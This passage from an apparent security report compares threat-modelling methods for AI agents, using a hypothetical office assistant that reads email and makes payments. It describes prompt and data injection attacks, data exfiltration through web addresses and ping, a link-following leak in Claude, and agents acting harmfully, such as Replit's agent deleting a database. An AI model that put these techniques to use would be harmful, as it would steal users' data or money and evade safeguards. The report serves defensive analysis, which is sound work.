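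*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The sign ≈ means the two outputs are almost the same. In both cases the attacker writes only in the untrusted data, but the model behaves as if the text came from a more privileged source.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on real products. A planted product review led web agents to press a purchase button while summarising reviews. To coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a forged author name made a stranger's command look like a maintainer's advice. A false record of a completed code review led the same agents to accept malicious code. The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but their explanations relied on the false information.

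In simulated tasks with GPT-5.2 and no added defences, data injection succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for planted instructions. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the planted instructions came from an existing public benchmark and developers had had a chance to train against similar attacks, while the 108 data injections were new. Newly written instructions might succeed much more often. The security news site The Hacker News reported in July that nobody had publicly documented a real attacker using data injection. Choi told the site that the three large companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team knew of no fix.

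In agent data injection, the agent is still trying to follow its user and the planted text need not contain any instructions, so the attack doesn't fit the usual account of indirect prompt injection. Choi and colleagues still class it as indirect prompt injection because the attacker has the same access and the model again mistakes the attacker's text for another part of the context. NIST's glossary definition, which refers to untrusted input joined to a more trusted prompt, is broad enough to include it.

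A broad definition leaves unclear where prompt injection ends and ordinary fraud begins. A thief could send an assistant a false invoice from his own address. The model might correctly read it as a message from a stranger and still believe its contents, as a human clerk might. Choi and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which other researchers hid invented experience in CVs to influence screening software. The software correctly read the claims as part of the CV. That boundary is sensible for studying how models fail, but a company that pays a false invoice loses the same amount whether or not the attack counts as prompt injection.

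David C of the NCSC argues that a hijacked agent is a confused deputy. On this view, the attack matters because the agent used its authority for the attacker's benefit, whether an order or a false fact led it to do so. A threat model for the office assistant should therefore list facts such as senders' addresses and records of completed checks among the things to protect, along with the instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also acknowledges that separating instructions from data would not be enough, because hostile data could still supply the details of a tool call, such as the account number for a payment.

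### Whether the model is an adversary

A model can do harm because an attacker steers it, it makes a mistake, or training has given it an aim that its owner doesn't share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted in every case. Software outside the model should block forbidden actions, and must withstand attacks by the model itself, much as an operating system has to handle any request from a hostile program.

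*Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly assumes that, after a successful injection, the attacker controls which tools the agent uses and everything it sends to them. Alongside four hostile capabilities, it lists "benign failure", meaning harm without an adversary. If the payment service enforces a spending limit, the limit works whether a thief planted the amount, the model misplaced a decimal point or the model contains a back door. This approach also covers incidents without an outside attacker, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face.

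Attacks and misbehaviour are also worth modelling separately. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes between attacks through hostile data, deliberately planted back doors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. These risks differ in how often they occur and in what would reduce them.

Suppose the assistant sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. A company that makes 200 payments a year should expect one error every 50 years. But if a thief discovers what triggers the error, he may be able to cause it whenever he likes. The error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the success rate of an attack. Giving an agent access to more money also doesn't make ordinary errors more common, though it may make thieves try harder. Counting errors and attacks together would make it impossible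 to tell whether attackers were responding to agents' greater reach.

Screening emails wouldn't stop a model with harmful aims of its own, since it wouldn't need an email to prompt it. It might also have more information about the company's safeguards than any outsider. Planted back doors are harder to classify, because an attacker chose the behaviour in advance but the company may see only a model that suddenly misbehaves.

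A user's harmless request can also look suspicious when it falls outside the agent's job. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* excludes such requests from its threat model but includes them in its tests, because a safeguard has to distinguish them from attacks.

A company can enforce the same limits whether harm comes from mistakes or attacks, but it still needs to estimate the two risks separately because limits don't prevent harm within the permitted range. For example, a $400 payment to the wrong account passes a $500 limit. If the payment was an ordinary mistake, a second check of the account number might prevent most repetitions, but a thief would look for a way to make the false number pass that check too.

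## Methods for building a threat model of an agent

A company that knows who might attack agents still has to work out where its own agent is exposed. Some methods for doing this start with the parts of the system, while others start with an attacker's goal, the owner's business or a catalogue of known attacks. These methods produce noticeably different lists of threats for the office assistant.

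### Drawing the data flows

Analysts usually begin with a data flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom. In words, the office assistant's diagram looks like this:

- The employee types a request into the assistant's software. This crosses no trust boundary unless someone else is using her login.
- The software copies email into the context. Anyone who knows her address can write to her.
- The software copies web pages into the context. The company knows nothing about most of their authors.
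- The document search copies passages from company files into the context. Any colleague with permission to edit those files can change what the model reads.
- The software sends the whole context to the model's provider, so the company's information passes to a supplier. A tool call comes back, and software that can act receives text that strangers may have influenced.
- The software sends an amount and an account number to the payment service. A bad decision by the model costs money only once it crosses this boundary.
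- The software requests a web page from whichever server hosts it. Information can leave the company this way.

In the last flow, opening a web page can send data out, because the address can contain text. A planted instruction could make the assistant open an address that ends in a colleague's salary, and the server's owner would find the figure in the server's logs. This flow is easy to miss because opening a page looks like reading.

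The assistant therefore has what Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls the lethal trifecta: it can see private data, read text from strangers, and send information out of the company. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) recommends checking every type of session for this combination. He thinks an agent with all three will leak data sooner or later, however well each part works.

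### STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a method in which the analyst checks each part of the system for six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers it a good starting point because it is fairly easy to understand and apply.

| Category | Meaning | Threat to the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief sends an invoice in the caterer's name |
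| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the stored quote to match a false invoice |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The employee denies requesting a payment, and the log shows only that the assistant made it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | The assistant opens a web address that contains a salary |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Someone fills the inbox with huge messages, and the assistant spends its budget reading them |
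| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A stranger who can only send email gets the use of the payment tool |

Schneider, who reviews the security of companies' agents, thinks STRIDE often gives false comfort. In a typical review he describes, every part of a company assistant passes because only authorised users can open the mailbox, the document search filters what it retrieves, few people can change the model's instructions, and each tool has a list of permitted actions. Yet a flaw in Microsoft Copilot called EchoLeak let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything and without needing to break any single part.

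This is mainly a criticism of checking parts separately. An analyst who follows the thief's email from the inbox to the payment service will recognise an elevation of privilege, as in the table's last row. Schneider agrees that STRIDE reveals an EchoLeak-style attack if the analyst applies it to the whole attack path.

### An attack tree for one payment

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards to the conditions for reaching it. Some conditions must hold together, while others are alternatives. Schneider warns that a vague goal such as "compromise the agent" makes the rest of the tree vague too. He suggests writing the goal as a sentence that names the attacker, what they want and why. For the office assistant, the goal could be "As a thief outside the company, I want the assistant to pay my invoice, so that I can withdraw the money before anyone notices."

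The thief succeeds only if all four of the following happen:

1. His text reaches the context, through any one of:
   - an email that the assistant reads
   - a web page that the assistant opens
   - a company document that he or an accomplice has edited
2. The model requests a payment to his account, because of either:
   - a planted instruction that it obeys
   - a false fact that it believes, such as a forged sender's name
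3. The payment service accepts the request.
4. He withdraws the money before the bank can reverse the payment.

The thief has three ways in and two ways of misleading the model, which makes six routes to the payment service. A perfect email filter would close two of them. All six depend on the payment service accepting the request and on the thief getting the money out, so a weakness at either point matters whichever route he takes. The STRIDE table contains most of the same threats but doesn't show that the routes share these two steps.

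The tree covers only one goal. Modelling a spy who wants the company's documents takes a separate tree, in which the web request replaces the payment. An analyst who doesn't think of the spy won't draw that tree.

### PASTA

The Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, or PASTA, begins with what the owner is trying to achieve. It has seven stages, which for the office assistant might go as follows:

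1. **Define objectives.** The company wants to pay small bills faster. It can tolerate losing a few hundred dollars a year, but not its customers' data.
2. **Define the technical scope.** The analysis includes the mailbox, web access, document search, payment service, model provider and the software library that connects them.
3. **Decompose the application.** The analysts draw the data flows and trust boundaries.
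4. **Analyse threats.** They decide that thieves would want payments and that a competitor might want customer lists.
5. **Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses.** They discover that the payment service checks the amount but not the account number.
6. **Model attacks.** They draw the attack tree and send planted invoices to a test copy of the assistant.
7. **Analyse risk and impact.** They estimate the likely losses and compare them with what the company said it could tolerate.

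Huang credits PASTA with encouraging analysts to consider attackers' motives and the effect on the business, but finds it complex and expensive to carry out. For an assistant that can spend only small sums, a full analysis could cost more than the thefts it would prevent, though the risk of a stolen customer list might still justify it.

### Behaviour decided at run time

In an ordinary payment program, a programmer has fixed the order of events, and the analyst can read it off the diagram. The office assistant's model chooses the order for each request. Four tools allow 1,024 possible sequences of five calls, and the model could write many different things in each call, so nobody can review every possibility. The model may also respond differently to the same email each time, so one harmless test run is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

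Schneider argues that STRIDE does not naturally account for three features of attacks on agents. First, an attacker's text can influence decisions many steps after the agent reads it. Second, the attack runs through several parts of the system, but an analyst using STRIDE assesses each part separately. Third, every step may be a legitimate use of the system, with no forged login or altered program to find.

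He illustrates this with a customer service system made up of several agents. A customer hides instructions in a support request. The agent that sorts requests passes them to an agent that looks up information, which passes them to an agent that can change accounts. That agent makes an unauthorised change because the request came from a trusted agent. Each agent has done its normal job, and a supervising agent records the change as legitimate.

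Attack trees handle this better than lists of threats to individual components. The tree for the false invoice lists the conditions the attack needs, so it remains valid whether the model searches the documents before or after opening the email. But it fails when the model finds a route that no analyst imagined. In his reviews, Schneider looks for such routes by following planted content through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. He then turns the worst routes into attack trees and asks what would happen if each safeguard failed.

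### MAESTRO

Huang created MAESTRO because he thought the older methods neglected machine learning and interactions between agents. The analyst divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats in each, then for attacks that cross between them. The office assistant's layers could contain these threats:

1. **Foundation models.** The rented language model has a back door.
2. **Data operations.** Someone adds a false quote to the searchable documents.
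3. **Agent frameworks.** The library that connects the model to the mailbox receives a malicious update.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure.** An intruder on the vendor's servers steals the payment credentials.
5. **Evaluation and observability.** The logs contain private emails, and too many people can read them.
6. **Security and compliance.** The company uses an AI filter to screen incoming mail, and an attacker learns how to get past it.
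7. **Agent ecosystem.** A fake agent poses as the caterer's ordering agent.

This search covers the servers, the logs and the mail filter, none of which appeared in the data flow diagram. An analyst could have included them in the diagram, but a fixed set of layers makes them harder to forget. The security layer applies to all six of the other layers.

In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to plant false data, which corrupts the model's next update. Under MAESTRO, the analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans safeguards, and keeps monitoring the system.

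Huang lists about 50 threats across the layers, and a company that only rents an assistant can do little about some of them, such as theft of the model, which is mainly the provider's problem. The most relevant threat is also hard to place. Huang mentions prompt injection by name under one of eight designs for agent systems, a chat agent with few constraints. A false invoice could belong under data operations, agent frameworks or the agent ecosystem. Huang created MAESTRO, so he has an interest in criticising rival methods, but Schneider, who had no part in creating it, shares some of his complaints and uses its layers as a final checklist.

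### OWASP's guides and Top 10

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). Longer companion guides include a catalogue of threats to agents, with suggested defences, and a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. The multi-agent guide adds four factors for analysts to consider: unpredictable output, autonomy, management of agents' identities, and communication between agents.

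| Risk | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email turns a request for a summary into a payment |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant sends out a document's contents through its web tool |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant searches with a manager's login and shows the employee files she can't open |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The mailbox library receives a malicious update |
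| Unexpected code execution | Not applicable, since the assistant can't run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false quote in the company's files misleads the assistant whenever a search finds it |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Not applicable while the assistant works alone |
| Cascading failures | Other automated systems rely on the record of a false payment |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The assistant reports that it has checked an invoice, and the employee approves it |
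| Rogue agents | The assistant makes payments that nobody requested or planted |

The list is quick to use, and the two risks that don't apply would become relevant if the vendor added a coding tool or let the assistant negotiate with suppliers' agents. The list also draws attention to the employee. *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), describes an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the company's rules. A false entry in the assistant's memory has influenced the check, and a finance clerk approves the fraudulent payment. If the company treats the clerk's approval as a safeguard, its threat model must also account for an attacker misleading the clerk.

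But the categories overlap. A single false invoice can hijack the assistant's goal, misuse its payment tool and exploit the employee's trust. The list also mixes attacks with malfunctions. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. No outsider was involved, so a count of incidents by OWASP category wouldn't show how many were attacks.

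### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue, groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker wants to achieve at that point. A thief who buys a copy of the office assistant to practise on is pursuing the tactic MITRE (2026) calls "AI Model Access". An analyst can describe the rest of the thief's attack in the same way and compare it with recorded cases.

The number of techniques in MITRE ATLAS keeps changing. In September 2025, it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. LatticeFlow AI's summary page, *MITRE / ATLAS*, gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates that version to February 2026 and describes it as an expansion, but also gives 84 techniques for a version from November 2025, so one of the counts may be slightly off. MITRE has since switched to monthly releases and published version 2026.07, so the current total is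 uncertain and probably higher than 84.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to compare attacks on different products. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order in which the techniques occurred. It then identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, similar to the payment service in the attack tree, which every route to the money passes through.

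Cunningham and Dotter report that the center has also begun writing instructions for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against companies' chatbots. A company could use these to test its own assistant. But a catalogue of known techniques can't include an attack that nobody has tried or published.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a sequence of stages that an attacker goes through to reach a goal. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown from a single trick into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They divide such an attack into seven stages, shown here with the office assistant:

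1. **Initial access.** A malicious email enters the context.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The email persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse, such as paying without confirmation.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The email makes the model find out which tools and files it can use, so that the attack can adapt.
4. **Persistence.** The email stays in the inbox, and the assistant reads it again whenever a search finds it.
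5. **Command and control.** The email directs the assistant to a web page for further instructions, which the thief can change whenever he likes.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents or systems.
7. **Actions on objective.** The assistant pays the thief.

An attacker can skip or combine stages, although command and control requires persistence. The office assistant offers no obvious route for lateral movement because it can't send email. If the vendor added that ability, a malicious message could copy itself to the employee's contacts, as researchers demonstrated in 2024 with a program called Morris II. Analysts can use the kill chain to see which stages a new tool would open up.

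Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They give both 15 and 21 as the number that covered at least four stages. Their table is closer to the higher figure, with 22 such cases: none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. Attacks have become more elaborate, but many of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to build. Only one case includes reconnaissance, and only two include command and control.

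### How the methods compare

| Method | Starts from | Produces | Several agents | Attacker's motive and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Parts of the system | Threats in six categories | No special treatment | Neither |
| Attack tree | One attacker's goal | Routes to the goal and the steps they share | Only if the analyst adds them | Motive in the goal; cost if the analyst adds it |
| PASTA | The owner's objectives | Risks ranked by effect on the business | No special treatment | Motive, but no separate stage for cost |
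| MAESTRO | Seven layers of technology | Threats within and across layers | Central to the method | Likelihood and harm, but not the attacker's profit |
| OWASP guides and Top 10 | Known risks to agents | Named risks with suggested defences | Separate risks for messages and cascades | Little on either |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques from research and incidents | An attack described in shared terms | Through individual techniques and cases | Immediate aims and evidence of use, but not cost |
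| Promptware kill chain | A planted prompt | The stages open to an attack | Lateral movement | Final aim, but not cost |

None of these methods, as their users describe them, requires an estimate of whether an attack would be worthwhile for the attacker. PASTA comes closest because it considers the attacker's motive. MAESTRO's ranking uses harm to the victim, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gain. Real attackers who used an ATLAS technique must have thought it worthwhile, but the catalogue doesn't record what they spent or earned.

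The kill chain describes parts of an agent's reach but does not put a value on them. Brodt and colleagues observe that a single poisoned page can affect every user whose agent retrieves it, with no extra work for the attacker, and that lateral movement multiplies the number of victims. They also note that the agent's permissions limit the damage. This report calls the number of victims breadth and the agent's permissions authority. To estimate the attacker's incentive from these, an analyst also needs the attacker's costs and chance of success.

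### Would two teams find the same threats?

A threat modelling method is more trustworthy if separate teams that apply it to the same system find mostly the same threats. Proponents of the newer schemes offer other kinds of evidence. Huang points to threats that older methods omit, and Schneider draws on his own reviews. The OWASP GenAI Security Project cites its many contributors and a board of expert reviewers. Their support shows that many specialists find the Top 10 reasonable, but two companies could still apply it differently.

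In related evidence, only 45 per cent of the attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues' two coders recorded appeared on both coders' lists. A company's analysts might agree even less, because they have to imagine attacks as well as recognise them. But they study one system instead of a whole literature, which should make the task easier.

A company can estimate how many threats it has missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 threats and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's threats. If it found the same share of all threats, there are about 30 in total, and the two teams together have identified 25. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of 30 is probably too low, because teams that use the same method tend to overlook the same threats.

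### Must a defender stop every attack?

A longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. Herley criticises what he calls the traditional threat model, in which one attacker faces one defender and keeps trying until something works. The defender must block every possible attack to be safe, and blocking only some does little good, since an attacker who finds 99 routes closed will take the hundredth. She therefore can't use the model to decide which routes to close first.

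Herley argues that this can't describe everyone's situation. Even if there were two million criminals for the two billion people then online, each would have 1,000 potential victims and couldn't pursue them all relentlessly. Most people ignore most security advice and still avoid regular harm. He acknowledges that few experts hold the strict view, and a popular textbook says that protection should match the value of what is protected. But he finds this advice too vague to help anyone decide which attacks to ignore.

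His own answer depends on the attacker's profit. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, because these attacks reach everyone. Defenders can neglect some attacks that need work for each victim, especially if suitable victims are rare, hard to recognise and hard to make money from. The office assistant's defenders therefore need to take a mass-mailed injection seriously, but can perhaps neglect a thief who watches the employee's screen through a window to learn when she pays her bills.

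However, some systems do face a determined adversary. Herley accepts this and considers the traditional model appropriate where security has to be very high. The Iran-linked group that spent 18 months assembling tools for water systems, for example, doesn't fit his profit condition. AI also weakens his comparison of the numbers of attackers and victims, since an automated criminal can pursue many more victims than a human one. The choice of model should therefore depend on the agent and its likely attackers. Most office assistants can do without protection against every conceivable attack, but an agent that controls a city's water supply may need something close to it.

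### Adding expected return to an attack tree

An attack tree is the easiest of these methods to extend with incentives, because it already contains the steps an attacker has to complete. Schneider notes that analysts can attach probabilities and costs to a tree. To estimate the attacker's expected return, they also need the number of targets and the gain from each success.

Where every condition must hold, the analyst multiplies the chances together. Each chance has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Where there are alternatives, the attacker picks the route with the highest return, which may not be the one most likely to work. Costs fall into two groups, those he pays once and those he pays for every attempt. If *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that all the steps succeed, *G* the gain per success, *c* the cost per attempt and *F* the one-off cost, then

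expected return = *N* × (*p* × *G* − *c*) − *F*

A thief who wants an AI office assistant to pay a false invoice could email the same invoice to everyone or tailor one to a particular firm. Suppose, using invented figures, that he asks for $400 and spends $5,000 developing the attack.

| | Same invoice to everyone | Tailored invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's firm uses the assistant | 1% | 50% |
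| Assistant reads the email and requests the payment | 2% | 30% |
| Payment service accepts | 50% | 80% |
| Thief keeps the money | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that all four happen | 0.002% | 6% |
| Average takings per attempt | $0.008 | $24 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.001 | $100 |

A thief who sends a million identical emails brings in $8,000, spends $1,000 on sending them, and makes $2,000 after the development cost. A tailored invoice is 3,000 times as likely to work, but he loses $76 on each one. An analyst who ranked these attacks by likelihood of success would put the tailored invoice first, although only the mass mailing makes money.

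This result can change with how much the assistant is allowed to pay. On average, a tailored invoice covers its own cost when a successful payment is worth more than about $1,670. If the company raised the limit and the thief could take $5,000 as easily as $400, he would earn an average of $200 per attempt and recover the development cost after targeting 25 firms. Analysts can therefore use the same tree to find which attacks become profitable when an agent gains more permissions.

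The result is only as reliable as the estimates. If the assistant fell for the mass email 1 per cent of the time instead of 2, the thief would lose $2,000. At 4 per cent, he would make $10,000. An analyst should try a range of values and assume that somebody may attempt any route near the break-even point.

When the attacker is a spy or a hostile government, the analyst should ask whether they can afford the route, not whether it would make a profit. Suppose a spy already knows that a firm uses the assistant, and each tailored email has a 30 per cent chance of getting him the document he wants. Ten emails cost him $1,000 and, if their outcomes are independent, give him a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, emails that use similar tricks tend to fail together, and an early failure may alert the firm. But a spy with a budget of $50,000 can afford to try many different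 tricks, so the analyst should keep this route in the threat model even if no thief could make money from it.

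## Ranking threats by reach and choosing defences

A company with dozens of agents can't draw an attack tree for each one and estimate what the attacks would cost. It can use two rules, the lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two, to decide which agents to examine first. Both depend only on an agent's permissions, so anyone who knows which tools the agent has can apply them in minutes.

### Two rules based on permissions

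The first rule is to avoid giving an agent the lethal trifecta of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reports that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data took out. But a user who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the trifecta, and no vendor can prevent this.

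The office assistant has all three. If the company lets it open only a fixed list of web addresses that it can't alter, a spy can no longer get salaries out through a web address. But a thief's false invoice still works, since the assistant still reads his email and can pay him. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and that hijacked agents can do worse.

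Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A.** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide some other reliable check.

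The office assistant breaks this rule too, since it reads strangers' mail, searches company documents and makes payments. Meta's solution for a hypothetical travel assistant would suit it well. The employee would confirm every payment, and the assistant would open only web addresses from a trusted source, not ones it composed itself. The company could instead restrict the assistant to mail from known senders and keep it off the open web. That would remove property A unless someone took over the caterer's account. Removing property B would stop the assistant from reading the mailbox.

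An assistant that satisfies the rule can still do harm. Suppose it can read everything but can't act without approval. A planted email leads it to tell the employee that the caterer has changed banks, and she sends the payment to the attacker's account herself. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't keep false information out of an agent's answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

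In a note he added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that the rule also permits agents that read untrusted content and can change things, though these may cause harm without access to anything private. For example, the company might have the assistant order office supplies from the web in a separate session with no access to mail or documents. A poisoned page could divert the order to a thief's shop. The rule forbids this only if the company considers a small budget a "sensitive system".

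The rule also applies to only one session at a time, but some attacks span two. The fake newsletter planted a false account number in the assistant's notes in March and caused harm in June, perhaps in a session with no untrusted mail. To catch this, the company would have to treat those notes as untrusted input.

David C of the NCSC passes on a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to spend the company's money, so an assistant that had just read a stranger's email couldn't spend it either. This would stop the assistant from paying the false invoice, but the caterer's genuine invoice also arrives by email, so the assistant couldn't pay that either unless the employee stepped in.

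These rules help find dangerous combinations, but they don't measure how dangerous an agent is. They treat an assistant that can spend $50 the same as one that can spend $5 million, and a product with ten users the same as one with ten million. A company that wants to rank the agents that fail the rules has to estimate how much harm each could do.

### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee adapt such an estimate from banking. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt it can't recover, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, the equivalent is

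expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of a harmful action builds up over a session. If each of *T* steps has a chance *h* of producing one, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 at each step, that is about 0.1 per cent over ten steps and nearly 0.2 per cent over twenty. Severity is the size of the harm times the fraction that the owner can't recover. To recover anything, the owner has to notice the harm in time and be able to reverse it. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that the action can reach.

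Suppose a thief gets the office assistant to send him $100. The company notices in time in half of such cases, and the bank returns the money in 80 per cent of those, so on average the company recovers $40 and loses $60. If the theft affects one account and happens in 0.1 per cent of sessions, the expected harm is 6 cents a session. If the false account number gets into a supplier list that 20 colleagues' assistants also use, and each of them pays the thief once, the blast radius is 20 and the expected harm is $1.20 a session.

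These factors resemble the chance of success, the gain and the number of targets in the attacker's expected return. But the attacker subtracts his costs, while the defender has to include accidents that benefit nobody. The defender can therefore use the attacker's return to judge which attacks are likely, at least from thieves, and expected harm to judge which of them would matter most.

Multiplying the factors' average values can badly understate the harm, because an attack tends to make all three factors worse together. The attacker makes a harmful action more likely, hides it from anyone who might reverse it, and looks for extra permissions to use. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, which used illustrative parameters, attacks occurred in 3 per cent of sessions. Multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 a session, but the true average was $1,775. Of the worst 1 per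 cent of sessions, 98 per cent were under attack. A company can avoid this error by estimating harm separately for sessions under attack.

### When growth undoes a defence

From the thief's side, the same theft is worth a little less. On average he keeps $60 of each $100 after the bank's reversals, and he pays $10 of that to a money mule, which leaves $50. Suppose his malicious email reaches 1,000,000 sessions, works in 0.1 per cent of them, and costs $10,000 to develop and send. His return is

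1,000,000 × 0.001 × $50 − $10,000 = $40,000

The vendor could cap payments at $5. Even if the thief kept the full $5 each time, he would take in $5,000 and lose $5,000 overall. Alternatively, the vendor could require the employee to approve each payment. If that made success ten times less likely, the thief's income and overall loss would be the same as with the cap.

Now suppose the product becomes popular and the same email reaches ten times as many sessions at no extra cost. With either defence alone, the thief takes in $50,000 and makes a profit of $40,000, the same profit as before the vendor added any defences.

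| Defence | Return at 1 million sessions | Return at 10 million sessions | Sessions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $490,000 | 200,000 |
| $5 cap | −$5,000 | $40,000 | 2 million |
| Approval | −$5,000 | $40,000 | 2 million |
| Both | −$9,500 | −$5,000 | 20 million |

The defences work as well as before, but growth in the number of users has made them inadequate. A vendor therefore has to review its defences as adoption grows, even if nobody has found a new weakness. The break-even figures show roughly when a review is due. A vendor that relies on the cap alone should add another defence well before an attacker can reach two million sessions.

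David C describes a similar delay with SQL injection. Those attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as companies build language models into most of their software.

Wider use of agents also increases harm that no thief profits from. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, notes that even moderate attack success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents act more often. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, people review an agent's most suspicious actions, but an irreversible catastrophe still gets through in about 0.066 per cent of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes, and at ten million it would be 6,600. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that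 an agent should be unable to take actions that could cause such a catastrophe.

### Which term a defence changes

Defences can be sorted by which part of the attacker's expected return they reduce or, for the last group, which costs they raise.

| Part of the return | Defences | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Trained resistance, filters, approval | The employee confirms each payment |
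| Gain per success | Narrow permissions, spending caps | The payment service limits the daily total and pays only known suppliers |
| Targets reached | Isolation between customers, variety among models | A poisoned note in one company's assistant can't reach another's |
| Cost and punishment | Monitoring, tracing, law | Logs help the police to connect a false invoice with its sender |

A spending limit that the payment service enforces holds whatever the model does. It has to cover the daily total as well as each payment, since a thief gains as much from ten payments of $5 as from one of $50. A limit also restricts honest work, so an assistant with a $5 cap can't pay a caterer.

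Companies can also limit what an attacker gains by restricting where data can go. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry a ChatGPT user's data to an attacker. The mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was meant for people whose position, work or data put them at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful. This is a sensible way to match a defence to reach, since a spy will put more effort into attacking a minister's assistant than a student's.

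Such restrictions work only if they cover every route. Anthropic's Claude was meant to open only web addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow links in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which needed permission to run many commands that could send data out but not to run "ping", a basic network test. A planted instruction could get the agent to leak passwords through ping. Inadequate control over where information could flow contributed to all eleven attacks analysed in that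 paper.

Requiring human approval is a weaker safeguard when people have to approve many actions, because they may stop reading them. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests, and 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code vets most actions itself instead of asking the user, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

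The thief in the example would still make $33,200 from a million sessions if employees refused only 13.6 per cent of false payments, but he would lose $4,500 if an automatic check stopped 89 per cent. However, these rates come from Anthropic's test of its own product, and the dangerous commands in that test were not necessarily written to deceive an automatic check. A clerk who approves two payments a week might also be more careful than a programmer who approves commands all day.

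Willison distrusts filters that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. A filter that really stopped 95 per cent would be very effective against the thief in the example, cutting his takings to $2,500 and leaving him with a loss of $7,500. But if he could spend another $10,000 to find a wording that always got past the filter, his takings would return to $50,000 and his profit would be $30,000. Willison's criticism is therefore strongest when attackers can keep trying. David C adds that lists of forbidden phrases are a poor defence because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

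David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to find an injection that works, and the early failures may give him away. Tracing and prosecuting him can then make an attack less worthwhile. These measures are less effective against someone who practises on his own copy of the product.

### How often injections still succeed

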